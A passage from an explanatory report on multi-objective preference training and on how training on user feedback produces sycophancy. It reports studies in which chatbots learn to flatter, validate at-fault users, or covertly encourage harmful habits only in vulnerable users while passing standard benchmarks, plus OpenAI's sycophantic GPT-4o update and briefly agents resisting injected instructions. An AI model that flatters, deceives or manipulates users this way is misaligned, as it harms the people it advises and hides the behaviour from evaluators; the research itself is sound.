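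Even so, it outperformed GRPO when Hu and colleagues trained coding models of four sizes on seven rewards, including valid syntax, running without errors and passing all tests. The share of problems solved, averaged over four benchmarks, was 0.8 to 4.2 percentage points higher than with GRPO. The largest model solved 51.5%, compared with 47.3% with GRPO and 48.9% with GDPO. On the benchmark closest to the training data, that model solved 55 of 228 problems, compared with 36 with GRPO and 37 with GDPO.

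CorrGRPO did not improve every separate measure. The same model's programs ran without errors 80.7% of the time after CorrGRPO and 85.5% after GRPO, even though this was one of the seven rewards. In another experiment, Hu and colleagues trained software agents to finish a user's task while resisting malicious instructions hidden in the material they read. For the smallest agent, the combined score rose from 60% with GRPO to 90% with CorrGRPO. Most of the gain came from finishing more tasks. The success rate of attacks rose slightly, from 0% to 1.5%, so someone who cared only about security would have preferred the GRPO agent.

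### Stated weights and actual influence

Even after normalisation, an objective's weight does not reliably show how much it influences training, because objectives also differ in difficulty. Liu, Dong and colleagues kept the weight on correct mathematics at 1 and lowered the weight on staying within the length limit. Cutting the length weight to 0.75 or 0.5 changed the share of overlong AIME answers by at most 1.3 percentage points, under either GRPO or GDPO. The share clearly rose only when the weight was cut to 0.25. Keeping an answer short is much easier than getting it right, and both methods had maximised the length reward within about 100 training steps.

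They had more success with a conditional length reward, given only when an answer is both short and correct. With GDPO, this raised the larger model's AIME accuracy from 53.1% to 57.7%, but also raised the share of overlong answers from 0.2% to 12.3%. With this reward, lowering the length weight steadily increased the share of overlong answers, as expected. However, the name "length" is now misleading because the reward also depends on correctness.

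A reward's influence on training also depends on how often it varies between responses to the same prompt. If every response to a prompt gets the same safety score, safety contributes nothing to the update for that prompt. *Make Sparse Rewards Count* (2026) shows that under GDPO, in idealised conditions, a reward's average squared advantage is proportional to the share of prompts on which it varies. If kindness scores differ on 90 prompts out of 100 and safety scores on only 10, the average squared advantage is nine times as large for kindness as for safety, even with equal weights. A rarely triggered safety objective is therefore easy to underweight by accident.

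Some methods deliberately change the weights during training. *Learn What's Left, Not What's Mastered* (2026) extends GDPO with a factor that adjusts each objective's weight according to how well the model has already mastered it. With such methods, the configuration file gives only the starting weights.

The stated weights therefore don't show how strongly training rewarded each objective. Evaluating each objective separately can show what changed, but attributing a change to a particular weight requires a second training run with that weight changed.

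### Multi-objective DPO

Developers can also combine objectives without reinforcement learning. Zhou and colleagues extended DPO into multi-objective DPO (MODPO). With two objectives, the developer first trains an ordinary reward model on the second one. The policy then learns from pairs that annotators judged by the first objective, with a penalty of −log σ(*z*) for each pair, where

$$z = \frac{1}{w}\Big(\beta d - (1-w)\,m\Big).$$

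Here *d* is the preferred response's log ratio minus the rejected response's, as in DPO. The margin *m* is the difference between the two responses' rewards under the second objective. The first objective has weight *w* and the second has weight 1 − *w*.

The derivation follows DPO. For the ideal policy, β*d* equals the gap in combined reward, which is *w* times the gap on the first objective plus (1 − *w*) times *m*. Solving for the gap on the first objective gives *z*, which the Bradley-Terry formula converts into the probability that annotators judging by that objective alone would make the recorded choice.

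Suppose β is 1, annotators who judge candour choose the blunt comment over the gentle one 75% of the time, a gap of 1.1, and the kindness reward model scores the blunt comment 1.5 lower. With weights of 0.8 on candour and 0.2 on kindness, the ideal *d* is 0.8 × 1.1 − 0.2 × 1.5 = 0.58, and the blunt comment's probability rises from 20% in the base model to 31%. With the same recorded choices but a weight of 0.5 on each, *d* is −0.20 and the probability falls from 20% to 17%.

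In theory, MODPO reaches the same ideal policies as reinforcement learning on the weighted sum. Zhou and colleagues found that it matched or beat reinforcement learning in their experiments and needed less computation. On a safety task, it took 4.0 hours of processor time per policy, compared with 13.8 for reinforcement learning. They used only automatic evaluators and list the lack of human evaluation as a limitation.

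MODPO still requires a new policy for every set of weights. Shen, Xia and colleagues instead give one model several output heads, which is one way to let users adjust the balance between objectives while they use it (*Simultaneous Multi-objective Alignment Across Verifiable and Non-verifiable Rewards*).

### Measuring conflict before training

If two objectives nearly always favour the same response, one policy can serve both and nobody needs to choose a weight. *Self-Improvement Towards Pareto Optimality* (2025) measures conflict as the share of response pairs that the objectives rank differently. In HelpSteer, a dataset in which people score responses on several qualities, the share was 12% for three objectives and 18% for all five. In BeaverTails, a safety dataset, it was 54% for helpfulness and harmlessness. When the researchers raised the share to 90%, policies trained on the data scored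 little better than the model they started from.

But removing the conflicting pairs has a drawback. The same study found that lower conflict generally narrowed the range of trade-offs the weights could produce. *Objective-Conditioned Active Preference Learning for Multi-Objective Alignment* (2026), which studies how to choose the comparisons most worth labelling, also concludes that conflicting pairs can be informative.

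Counting labels may miss conflicts that appear only in training. In *Hummer*, Jiang, Wu and colleagues (2024) trained a reward model on all the objectives in a dataset, trained copies of it further on one objective each, and measured how much performance on the others fell. This requires a training run for every objective. *When Scores Conflict with Preferences* (2026) describes a check for DPO that takes less compute. It uses statistics of the dataset to predict whether training will push a policy away from a separate criterion such as length or safety, and its predictions were correct in every domain the researchers tested.

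### Seven pairs of objectives

In *Which Objectives Need a Dial?*, David Tsoi and Esra Dönmez of the University of Stuttgart tested whether two measurements that take little compute could predict the results of MODPO. The first was the conflict rate, the share of response pairs on which two objectives disagree. For the second, they had the base model answer a set of prompts, scored each answer on both objectives, and calculated the correlation between the scores. A low conflict rate and a high correlation should mean that training can improve both objectives together.

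Tsoi and Dönmez paired helpfulness with each of seven second objectives, four from HelpSteer and three from UltraFeedback, a larger dataset scored by GPT-4. For verbosity, they trained one set of policies towards longer answers and another towards shorter ones, which made eight settings in total. In each setting, they trained five or six policies with different weights on the two objectives. They then scored the policies' answers to 400 prompts with ArmoRM, a reward model that rates several objectives.

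| Second objective | Dataset | Score correlation | Conflict rate | Weights at which both objectives improved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | HelpSteer | 0.98 | 3% | All five |
| Coherence | HelpSteer | 0.91 | 7% | All five |
| Complexity | HelpSteer | 0.10 | 20% | Two of five |
| Longer answers | HelpSteer | −0.16 | 23% | One of six |
| Shorter answers | HelpSteer | 0.16 | 77% | None |
| Honesty | UltraFeedback | 0.85 | 18% | None |
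| Following instructions | UltraFeedback | 0.88 | 16% | None |
| Truthfulness | UltraFeedback | 0.81 | 19% | None |

For HelpSteer, the measurements worked well at the extremes. Correctness and coherence improved along with helpfulness at every weight. Brevity clearly conflicted with helpfulness. With a weight of 0.1 on helpfulness, answers averaged 41 words and were less helpful than the base model's. With a weight of 0.8, they averaged 217 words and were more helpful.

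For UltraFeedback, the measurements did not predict the results. The correlations were high and the conflict rates moderate, but at every weight, every policy scored below the base model on the second objective. Taken at face value, this would mean that a model trained on this data cannot become both more helpful and more honest.

The policies' answers suggest a different explanation. The base model for UltraFeedback averaged 234 words per answer, while the trained policies averaged about 600 to 970. At least about nine in ten of their answers repeated a four-word sequence. Tsoi and Dönmez generated these answers by always taking the most probable next token, which can make a model repeat itself in a loop.

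They therefore generated new answers from the same policies, penalising repetition and blocking repeated four-token sequences. The new answers were about half as long. On UltraFeedback, average scores rose by 0.10 to 0.15 on both objectives, a large change for scores that had mostly been between 0.4 and 0.5. On HelpSteer, no setting's average changed by more than 0.04.

Small changes can still reverse a result. The study's detailed scores also cover the base model under the new procedure. In six of the eight settings, the policies' average scores now beat the base model's on both objectives at every weight. These settings include honesty and following instructions, which had failed at every weight, and longer answers, which had succeeded at only one. Shorter answers remained a trade-off. Truthfulness also stayed below the base model at every weight, with a best score of 0.574 against the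 base model's 0.595, so repetition does not explain all of the UltraFeedback failure.

The check also does not prove that the other objectives are compatible. The new procedure changed the wording and content of the answers as well as their length, and the same reward model, ArmoRM, scored both versions. Tsoi and Dönmez cannot tell whether the new answers were better or whether ArmoRM simply gives repetitive answers lower scores, so they call for an independent evaluator. ArmoRM's training data included HelpSteer and UltraFeedback, which is another reason to use one.

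The maximum length of the training examples also affected the results. With a limit of 512 tokens, only about a third of the HelpSteer pairs remained, and correctness and helpfulness no longer improved together at the higher weights. Tsoi and Dönmez trained each policy only once, from one 7-billion-parameter model per dataset, so some of these differences may be due to chance.

They also retrained the second objective's reward model on conflicting pairs alone. For following instructions, this moved the results towards a trade-off but didn't quite produce one, which suggests that the conflict rate isn't enough by itself to cause a trade-off. The conflicting pairs also differed from the others in number and content, so the experiment cannot isolate the effect of conflict.

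### Reaching weights that nobody trained

Users may want a combination of preferences that no policy was trained for. In *Personalized Soups*, Jang, Kim and colleagues (2023) trained one policy for each preference, then averaged the policies' parameters to serve combinations. They used three pairs of opposing preferences, such as concise or detailed answers. Taking one preference from each pair gives eight combinations from six policies. Ten pairs would give 1,024 combinations from 20 policies.

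GPT-4, acting as judge, compared the averaged policies with a single policy that had trained on all eight combinations and received the user's preferences in its prompt. It preferred the averaged policies in 53% of the decided cases, while human judges preferred them in only 44%. Averaging takes much less compute, but these results suggest that people noticed some loss of quality.

Tsoi and Dönmez compared averaging with training a policy directly at the desired weight, using helpfulness and harmlessness, which do conflict. They started with six policies, with helpfulness weights of 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1, and tried to match policies trained at 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9. One method used the nearest of the six policies, and another averaged the two neighbours. A third used the nearest of only three policies, at 0, 0.5 and 1. The table gives each method's average distance from the directly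 trained policies, excluding the one at 0.5.

| Method | Difference in helpfulness score | Difference in harmfulness score |
|---|---|---|
| Nearest of six policies | 1.06 | 2.32 |
| Nearest of three policies | 2.01 | 2.79 |
| Average of two neighbours | 1.11 | 1.18 |

For comparison, raising the weight from 0 to 1 changed the helpfulness score by 10.7 and the harmfulness score by 15.6, so averaging was off by roughly a tenth of that range. Tsoi and Dönmez found no clear difference between averaging and direct training in five of their ten comparisons, though this does not show that the policies were equivalent.

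Averaging failed most at a helpfulness weight of 0.9, where the averaged policy scored 6.81 for helpfulness and the directly trained policy it was meant to match scored 4.75. The gap may be partly due to the directly trained policy, which was less helpful than the one trained at 0.8 (5.80) despite the greater weight on helpfulness. With only one training run per weight, it is unclear whether that drop is a real effect or an accident of training.

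### How many settings there are to test

A weight alone doesn't establish how a policy behaves, so an evaluator has to test the settings that users can choose. If the weights move in steps of 0.1 and add up to 1, there are 11 settings for two objectives, 66 for three, 286 for four and 1,001 for five.

For five objectives, answering 400 prompts at each of the 1,001 settings would produce about 400,000 responses and two million scores. Repeating the test with a second way of generating text would double both figures, even before the evaluator divides users into groups. Steps of 0.2 would reduce the settings to 126, but the evaluator would have to assume that behaviour changes smoothly between them, and the dip between 0.8 and 0.9 makes that doubtful. A developer could create all 1,001 policies by averaging five trained ones, which would save most of the training, but every averaged policy would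 still need its own test.

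## What the trained model does with users who want different things

A model trained with fixed weights on its objectives can still treat users differently, because its policy responds to what each user writes. Suppose some of a chatbot's users privately want reassurance and give high ratings when they get it. Training can raise those ratings in two ways. With targeting, the model learns to please these users specifically and treats the rest normally. With a threshold shift, it becomes readier to reassure every user, including those who would rather hear that they are wrong. Which one develops seems to depend mainly on whether the policy can detect what the user wants.

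### What the policy can see

The formula for the ideally trained policy applies to one prompt at a time. If two users send the same text with the same background information, the policy has the same distribution over responses for both. It therefore depends on the average reward across everyone who might have sent that text, much as a reward model without context averages its annotators' preferences into something like a Borda count.

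In the case of the application essay, suppose the base model gives uncritical praise 30% of the time. A quarter of the students want reassurance, and their satisfaction, on a scale from 0 to 1, is 0.6 higher after praise than after criticism. For the other students it is 0.1 lower. If every student writes the same request, praise earns 0.25 × 0.6 − 0.75 × 0.1 = 0.075 more than criticism on average. If each student states what they want, praise earns 0.6 more with the first group and 0.1 less with the second. With β = 0.2, the formula gives these rates of uncritical praise:

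| Model | Students who want reassurance | Other students | All students |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| Trained with wishes hidden | 38% | 38% | 38% |
| Trained with wishes stated | 90% | 21% | 38% |

The second row shows a threshold shift. The third shows something close to targeting, although the model also becomes a little harsher with the other students. Both have the same overall rate of praise, so an evaluator who looked only at the average couldn't tell them apart.

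Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out the general condition for agreement to rise. Let *p* be the probability that the base model agrees with the view in a given prompt, *M*₁ the average of *e*^(*r*/β) over responses that agree, and *M*₀ the average over responses that do not. Ideal training changes the probability of agreeing by

$$\frac{p(1-p)\,(M_1 - M_0)}{p\,M_1 + (1-p)\,M_0}.$$

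Agreement rises whenever *M*₁ is larger than *M*₀. Under light training, this means agreeing responses earn a higher average reward. Under heavy training, a few agreeing responses with extremely high rewards can be enough, even if most score badly.

The size of the change also depends on how consistently the base model gives the same answer. If agreeing always gets 0.5 more reward and β is 1, a model that agreed 34% of the time will agree 46% of the time after training, while one that agreed 2% of the time will agree only 3.3% of the time. Threshold shifts should therefore be largest on questions where the base model's answers vary, such as, perhaps, who was to blame in a family quarrel.

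### Targeting a small group

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained chatbots on the reactions of simulated users played by other language models. They started from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which had already had safety training. In each round, the chatbot held a batch of conversations, and a second model rated its replies from 1 to 10 from the user's point of view. The researchers treated the best-rated sixteenth of the conversations as thumbs-up and the worst sixteenth as thumbs-down. They then updated the chatbot with Kahneman-Tversky Optimization, a relative of DPO that learns from single responses marked good or bad instead of from pairs.

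In one setting, users brought the chatbot problems they might take to a therapist, such as gambling, smoking or theft. Some users were "gameable", meaning they gave high ratings to replies that encouraged the harmful habit. When every user was gameable, the chatbot learned within a few rounds to encourage these habits. When a pharmacist with a gambling problem planned to take medication from work and sell it, one trained model told her the plan was clever.

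Williams and colleagues then mixed gameable users with users who rewarded sound advice. Each conversation began with notes about the user, written as if they were the chatbot's memory of earlier sessions. The notes implied that gameable users were gullible or over-dependent on the chatbot and that the others were independent. Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the chatbot learned to behave harmfully with them and appropriately with everyone else.

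The cue can be unrelated to vulnerability. In a follow-up where half the users were gameable, the notes differed only in that gameable users liked red and the others liked blue. The chatbot learned to target the gameable users faster than it had from descriptions of gullibility, perhaps because a description of a gullible patient had made the original model more careful.

In another version, both kinds of user opened with identical messages, so only their later replies could reveal which kind they were. The trained chatbot behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with gameable users and 20% with the others. Williams and colleagues expect these rates to change with the proportion of gameable users, because a policy that can only guess at the user's type does best by acting on how likely each type is. When the user's type is only partly visible, the chatbot can therefore show some of both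 behaviours.

Average scores are a poor way to detect a model that targets particular users. If 2% of users are gameable and a model harms all of them and nobody else, the overall rate of harm is 2%. A random sample of 100 conversations would include none of these users about 13% of the time. Standard benchmarks are even worse at detecting the behaviour because their prompts do not contain the notes that trigger it. On two tests of sycophancy and one of toxic language, training often had no effect on the scores, even when every user in training had been gameable. When 2% had been gameable, the trained model's scores did not differ from the original model's.

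Mixing ordinary safety data into the training made this problem worse. The safety data improved benchmark scores but barely reduced harmful behaviour in the therapy setting, even when it made up as much as 75% of the mix. Language models acting as judges could recognise open encouragement of harmful habits, but only when they saw conversations like those used in training. An outside tester who doesn't know what those conversations looked like will not have that advantage.

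These experiments show that training can produce targeting, but they don't measure how often it does. The simulated users rewarded some very crude encouragement, and Williams and colleagues had no real users to compare them with. They point out that paid annotators are harder to target than users. The policy normally has no information about who will judge its response, so it can exploit only the weaknesses that annotators share on average.

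### When the policy cannot see the goal

*Lowering the Bar for Everyone* (Zhang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) directly tested what happens when users' goals are hidden. It used the training environment from *RLVER* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2025), which was built at Tencent to make chatbots more empathetic. A language model plays a user with a persona, a problem and a hidden intention. After each of the chatbot's replies, this model updates an emotion score from 0 to 100, and the final score, divided by 100, is the chatbot's reward. In *RLVER*, this training raised a 7-billion-parameter model's score on an emotional support benchmark from 13.3 to 79.2, close to the scores of much larger commercial models.

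The environment has 500 user profiles, and in 24.6% of them the user privately wants to hear that they did nothing wrong. Zhang and colleagues left this share unchanged or set it to 0%, 12% or 50%, and kept the rest of the training the same. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO, using three random seeds for each condition except the 12% one, which they ran once.

The test used 1,000 posts from Reddit's "Am I the Asshole?" forum, where people describe a conflict and other members vote on who was in the wrong. Voters had judged 500 of the posters to be at fault and 500 not. Two language models from different families, Qwen3.6 and Gemma-4, labelled each reply. A reply counted as an endorsement only if it told the poster that they were not in the wrong and named no fault of theirs. Two human annotators checked 150 of the labels. Where the humans agreed with each other, both models' labels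 matched theirs at least 96% of the time.

The base model endorsed 34% of at-fault posters, based on Qwen3.6's labels. After training without validation-seeking users, it endorsed 34% to 36%. The rate rose by 3.1 points for every 10 percentage points of validation-seekers in the mix, or by 4.4 points based on Gemma-4's labels.

Asking for honesty made almost no difference. The researchers added a sentence to each post asking the model to be direct if the poster was in the wrong. Across the six runs with 24.6% or 50% validation-seekers, endorsement of at-fault posters rose by an average of 11.1 points with this request and 12.7 points without it. The request prevented an estimated 13% of the rise, with a confidence interval from −18% to 34%, so it may have prevented none. It also had little effect on the base model, lowering endorsement by 3.7 points as scored by one judge and 0.8 points as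 scored by the other.

The rise varied a lot between runs. With the honesty request, two runs with 24.6% validation-seekers produced rises of 13.4 and 6.4 points, and two with 50% produced rises of 10.6 and 20.9 points. Over all ten runs, the rise clearly grew with the share of validation-seekers, but a developer who trained only one model at each share could easily have seen the opposite trend.

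### Discrimination and criterion

More endorsement of at-fault posters could mean that the model had become worse at recognising fault, or that it recognised fault as well as before but endorsed everyone more readily. Zhang and colleagues separated these two explanations with signal-detection theory, which psychologists use to distinguish how well someone detects a thing from how readily they report it.

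The theory pictures each post as giving the model some amount of evidence that the poster is blameless. The amounts form one bell curve for posters who are not at fault and another, lower on the scale, for posters who are. The model endorses whenever the evidence exceeds a cut-off. Let *H* be the share of not-at-fault posters it endorses (hits) and *F* the share of at-fault posters it endorses (false alarms). The standard measures are

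$$d' = z(H) - z(F), \qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\big[z(H) + z(F)\big],$$

where *z* is the inverse of the cumulative normal function Φ, so *z*(0.5) is 0 and *z*(0.84) is about 1. Discrimination, *d*′, is the distance between the two curves in standard deviations. The criterion, *c*, is the position of the cut-off relative to the midpoint between the curves, and a lower value means a greater readiness to endorse.

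The base model endorsed 61% of not-at-fault posters and 34% of at-fault ones. Since *z*(0.61) = 0.279 and *z*(0.34) = −0.412, its discrimination is 0.279 + 0.412 = 0.69. Its criterion is −½(0.279 − 0.412) = 0.07, which puts it almost exactly halfway between the curves.

According to Qwen3.6's labels, raising the share of validation-seekers by 50 points lowered *c* by 0.46 and raised *d*′ by 0.12. The second row of this table applies those changes to the base model. For contrast, the third row shows a hypothetical case where at-fault posters receive the same extra endorsement but other posters receive none.

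| Case | Not-at-fault posters endorsed | At-fault posters endorsed | *d*′ | *c* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 61% | 34% | 0.69 | 0.07 |
| With the measured effect of 50% validation-seekers | 79% | 50% | 0.81 | −0.39 |
| If the model had lost discrimination | 61% | 50% | 0.28 | −0.14 |

An accuracy score would not show the change in the second row. If a reply counts as correct when the model endorses a poster who was not at fault or declines to endorse one who was, the base model gets 63.5% right and the trained model gets nearly 65%. Accuracy rises because the extra endorsements of posters who were not at fault slightly outweigh the extra endorsements of those who were. But the chance that the model endorses a poster who was at fault also rises, from one in three to one in two.

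With the Gemma-4 labels, the criterion falls more, by 0.69, and discrimination does not clearly change. Both analyses assume that the two bell curves have the same width, and one pair of rates per run is not enough to confirm this. The conclusion depends little on that assumption, because the raw percentages also show that endorsement rose in both groups.

### Ruling out other causes

Runs with more validation-seekers also moved further from the base model, which might itself have increased endorsement. But when Zhang and colleagues compared versions of the model at equal KL divergence, those trained with more validation-seekers still showed more endorsement. In versions trained without validation-seekers, endorsement changed by at most 3 points, however far the model had drifted.

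Another experiment replaced the emotion score with a rating of the whole conversation from 1 to 10. The model giving the rating was not given the user's profile or the emotion score, and its instructions did not mention agreement. For at-fault posters who asked for honesty, endorsement was still 13.1 points higher after training with 50% validation-seekers than after training with none, compared with 17.4 points under the emotion reward. The rating was based partly on the user's replies, so contented users probably raised it, which would make their contentment part of the reward even though the reward's written definition does not mention it.

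The training conversations help explain why targeting did not develop. Guessing a user's goal from their first message gave a balanced accuracy of only 63%, where chance is 50%. The policy also rarely challenged anyone during exploration, so users who would have welcomed a challenge seldom had one to reward. Endorsement of users who wanted reflection or analysis rose from 71% to 92% during training.

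### Training with the goal stated

In further runs with the original 24.6% mix, the policy was given the user's goal, either in its instructions or in the user's first message. It then learned to direct its extra endorsement mostly at users who wanted validation. When the goal was validation, it endorsed at least 96% of posters, whether or not they were at fault. When the goal was something else, it endorsed at-fault posters less often than the base model did, by 5 to 31 points depending on the run, according to Qwen3.6. Endorsement of at-fault posters who asked for honesty still rose slightly, by about 3.5 points.

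Only the visibility of the goal changed, so this is the best evidence that visibility determines which of the two behaviours the model shows. It doesn't show how to make a better model, because endorsement still depended no more on who was at fault than it did in the base model, and most real users don't say that they want validation.

It is also unclear what counts as visible. In one run, the researchers marked each type of user with an arbitrary tag, and targeting did not develop. Williams and colleagues had produced targeting with favourite colours. This one run cannot resolve the disagreement, because it settled into a different pattern of rewards and the two studies used different algorithms and tasks.

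### Benchmarks that missed the shift

Zhang and colleagues ran three standard benchmarks on their trained models, whose endorsement of at-fault posters had risen by 6 to 25 points.

| Benchmark | What it measures | Result after training |
|---|---|---|
| ELEPHANT, validation score | Emotional validation in replies to the same Reddit posts | Between 8.4 points lower and 1.8 higher than the base model |
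| SycophancyEval | Whether answers give way to a user's stated view or doubts | Within about 4 points of the base model for the Qwen models |
| EQ-Bench 3 | Emotional intelligence in conversation | 48 to 58, against 50.3 for the base model, with no relation to the share of validation-seekers |

ELEPHANT's validation score counts most warm replies as validating, even those that also say what the poster did wrong, so it measures kindness, which a candid reply can also have. SycophancyEval uses mainly factual questions, and the model may have given its answers too high a probability for a small difference in reward to change them. Zhang and colleagues found the shift because they separated the posters who were at fault from the others and added a request for honesty, which none of the three benchmarks does.

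### A failed prediction and other limits

Before testing models released by other groups, the researchers registered a prediction that two of them would be more likely than their base models to endorse at-fault posters who asked for honesty. One, from the original RLVER project, showed a rise of 3.1 or 5.6 points, depending on the judge. The other, MINT-4B, showed no rise under Qwen3.6 (−0.4 points) and a barely detectable one under Gemma-4 (2.6 points), so the prediction failed. Five of the six usable models showed a rise under both judges. These models also differ from their base models in training data, rewards and algorithm, so the comparison can't show that the mix of users was responsible.

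The controlled experiments used small models and one family of simulated users. A partial repetition with Llama-3.1-8B produced rises of about 20 points when 50% of users were validation-seekers, but one Llama run with no validation-seekers also produced a rise of 6 points. Qwen3.6 simulated the users and was one of the two main judges, so the Gemma-4 and human labels are important. Zhang and colleagues trained on Chinese conversations and tested on single replies to English posts. The size of the effect depends on how much more the simulated validation-seekers reward endorsement than other replies, and nobody has measured that difference for real users of such a chatbot.

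Real preference data suggests that the pressure to agree with users may often be weaker. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) examined three collections of human choices. For each, it calculated the chance that the chosen response agreed with the user more than the rejected one did, minus the chance that it agreed less. The difference was 10.6 points for Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, 8.6 for Chatbot Arena and 1.5 for Community Alignment, which sampled annotators in five countries. Much of the preference for agreement appeared where the user was right.

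But the difference depends heavily on the source of the data. When users made invalid moral or interpersonal claims, it was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena, where people vote on answers to their own questions, and −2.3 in Community Alignment. The Arena figure covers the kind of question that Zhang and colleagues tested. Bhattacharjee and colleagues did not train models on these choices, so they cannot say how large a shift training on either dataset would cause.

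The study also tested 14 released models with made-up user profiles. Placing a one-paragraph profile that matched the user directly before the question raised inappropriate agreement by an average of 7.0 points, ranging from 0.3 for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. A profile of somebody else made little difference. The models were evidently responding to the information they could see about the user, as a targeting model would, though the study didn't trace this to their fine-tuning. An evaluator who tests a chatbot with its memory empty may still underestimate how often it agrees with people it has information about.

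### The GPT-4o update

A shift of this kind can pass a company's tests, as it did when OpenAI updated GPT-4o in April 2025 and added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions.

Before the launch, OpenAI ran automatic evaluations of the model's abilities and behaviour, and most of the results looked good. It also ran an A/B test, which compares two versions on randomly chosen groups of people, with a small number of users. Their ratings, choices between paired responses and use of the product suggested that they liked the new version. Some expert testers said that the model felt slightly off, but none of the evaluations OpenAI used to decide on a launch tracked sycophancy. OpenAI launched the model because of the users' response and later called this the wrong decision.

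The A/B test was a weak check because its measures included thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of signal the update had trained the model to improve. A model that had become too agreeable would likely do well on it. The test could show that more users were pleased, but not whether they had received better advice or just the answer they hoped for.

OpenAI finished releasing the update on Friday 25 April. By Sunday it had enough evidence of a problem to change the model's system prompt, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. It then added sycophancy tests to its launch process and committed to blocking launches over behaviour problems, even when A/B test results are good.

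OpenAI's account does not break the behaviour down by type of user, and "sycophancy" could describe either a model that flatters everyone or one that flatters only those who respond to it. OpenAI says that memory of a user made the problem worse in some cases, which would be consistent with some targeting, but that it has no evidence of a broad effect.

### Training on "love" reactions

Two months later, researchers at Meta published *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025), a more detailed study of training on users' reactions. They used the heart emoji that people can attach to a message from the Meta AI chatbot. Only about 0.1% of messages receive one. They chose it partly because new users who gave more hearts on their first day were more likely to be using the chatbot a week or two later, although this is only a correlation.

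The researchers trained a reward model on a million responses to predict whether each would receive a love reaction (a heart). They then used it to fine-tune a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, along with separate rewards for helpfulness (weighted 0.7) and safety (weighted 0.3). The three versions of the model differed only in the weight on love reactions. Each answered at least a million prompts from randomly assigned users.

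| Version | Weight on love reactions | Change in love reactions | Change in helpfulness score | Responses containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0 | – | – | 0.72% |
| Moderate | 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| Aggressive | 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

The percentage gains are relative to a very low rate. The aggressive version received about 1,280 hearts per million responses, compared with 1,000 for the baseline. The confidence interval for the moderate version's gain runs from about 0.7% to 19%. Even that may be too narrow, because the calculation treats every prompt as independent, although one user can leave many hearts.

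The rise in "bye" came from the training data, where people often added a heart to close a conversation warmly, and messages containing "bye" were about twice as likely as the average message to receive one. The aggressive version sometimes said goodbye repeatedly to users who had not asked to leave. Both versions trained on hearts also asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline, and their tone became more cheerful. Their safety scores fell, partly because people rarely give a heart to a refusal, even a justified one.

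Across ten earlier versions of the chatbot, the reward model's average score had a correlation of 0.95 with the rate of love reactions from real users, which it was built to predict. Han and colleagues propose using the model to block releases that would please users less, alongside separate checks on helpfulness, accuracy and safety. They warn that, used alone, it would put too much weight on a positive tone.

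The gains in hearts were largest in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship, which had already attracted the most hearts. The policy could recognise such conversations from their text, so it might have learned a special manner for them, but the goodbyes to confused users suggest that some of the change spread further. The study compares types of conversation, not types of user. Because it counts only hearts, a user who disliked the new cheerfulness and one who never uses emoji both count as zero.

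## Whether separate preferences can be recovered from the data

To test a model against each preference its users hold, an evaluator has to know what those preferences are. If nobody recorded them, inferring them from the feedback may be impossible, because very different populations can produce the same pooled choices. When that happens, collecting more pooled choices won't show which population is the real one. This is a problem of identifiability, which is whether an unlimited amount of the available kind of data would be enough to determine which of several explanations is true.

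### What pooled choices leave out

Suppose half of a chatbot's users favour response *a* over response *b* by a reward gap of *t*, and the other half favour *b* by the same gap. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the share of all choices that go to *a* is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,\sigma(t) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\sigma(-t) = \tfrac{1}{2},$$

because σ(−*t*) = 1 − σ(*t*). The answer is 50% for every *t*. At *t* = 0 nobody cares which response they get. At *t* = 5 each camp picks its favourite more than 99% of the time. The pooled record is the same in both cases, and a reward model fitted to it scores the two responses equally.

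Uneven splits have the same problem. Suppose two types of user are equally common, and one favours *a* by 3 while the other favours *b* by 1. The first type chooses *a* 95% of the time and the second 27%, so *a* is chosen 61% of the time overall, and the average gap is 1 in favour of *a*. An evaluator would also see 61% if 84% of users favoured *a* by 1 and 16% favoured *b* by 10, but the average gap would then be 0.76 in favour of *b*.

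Siththaranjan and colleagues had proved that anonymous preference data cannot always be used to rank responses by average benefit when each person always makes the same choice. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) extends the result to any continuous model of choice, including Bradley-Terry. Its Proposition 5.2 shows that no M-estimator can consistently estimate how much the reward gap varies between users from anonymous data. An M-estimator is any method that picks the answer with the lowest average penalty over the data, which covers most practical machine learning. An estimate is consistent if it approaches the truth as the data grow. So anonymous choices don't reveal even how much users disagree, let alone who disagrees with whom.

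### Asking the same person twice

A second answer from the same person adds the missing information. In the population with two opposed camps, the chance that one person gives the same answer twice is

$$\sigma(t)^2 + \sigma(-t)^2.$$

This rate is 50% at *t* = 0 and 79% at *t* = 2. Two different people picked at random still agree only 50% of the time. The difference between the two rates therefore measures the extent to which people have lasting preferences that differ from one another's.

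*What Does Disagreement Mean?* (Saravanan, Salla and Kota, 2026) adds a third possibility, that people have no preference and choose only because the form makes them. The table shows four populations that all split 50/50 when each person must make a single choice.

| Population | Two different people agree | One person agrees with themselves | Would choose "no preference" if allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
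| Everyone's preference changes from moment to moment | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| Two opposed camps, *t* = 2 | 50% | 79% | 0% |
| Two opposed camps that never waver | 50% | 100% | 0% |
| Nobody has a preference | 50% | 50% | 100% |

A developer might average out the first kind of disagreement as noise, but offer the two camps different answers. If nobody has a preference, the developer may need to ask a better question. Saravanan and colleagues prove that anonymous forced choices show only how far people overall lean towards one response. Repeated answers from the same people also reveal lasting disagreement, and an option to abstain reveals the share of people without a preference. Only a dataset with both can be used to tell all these populations apart.

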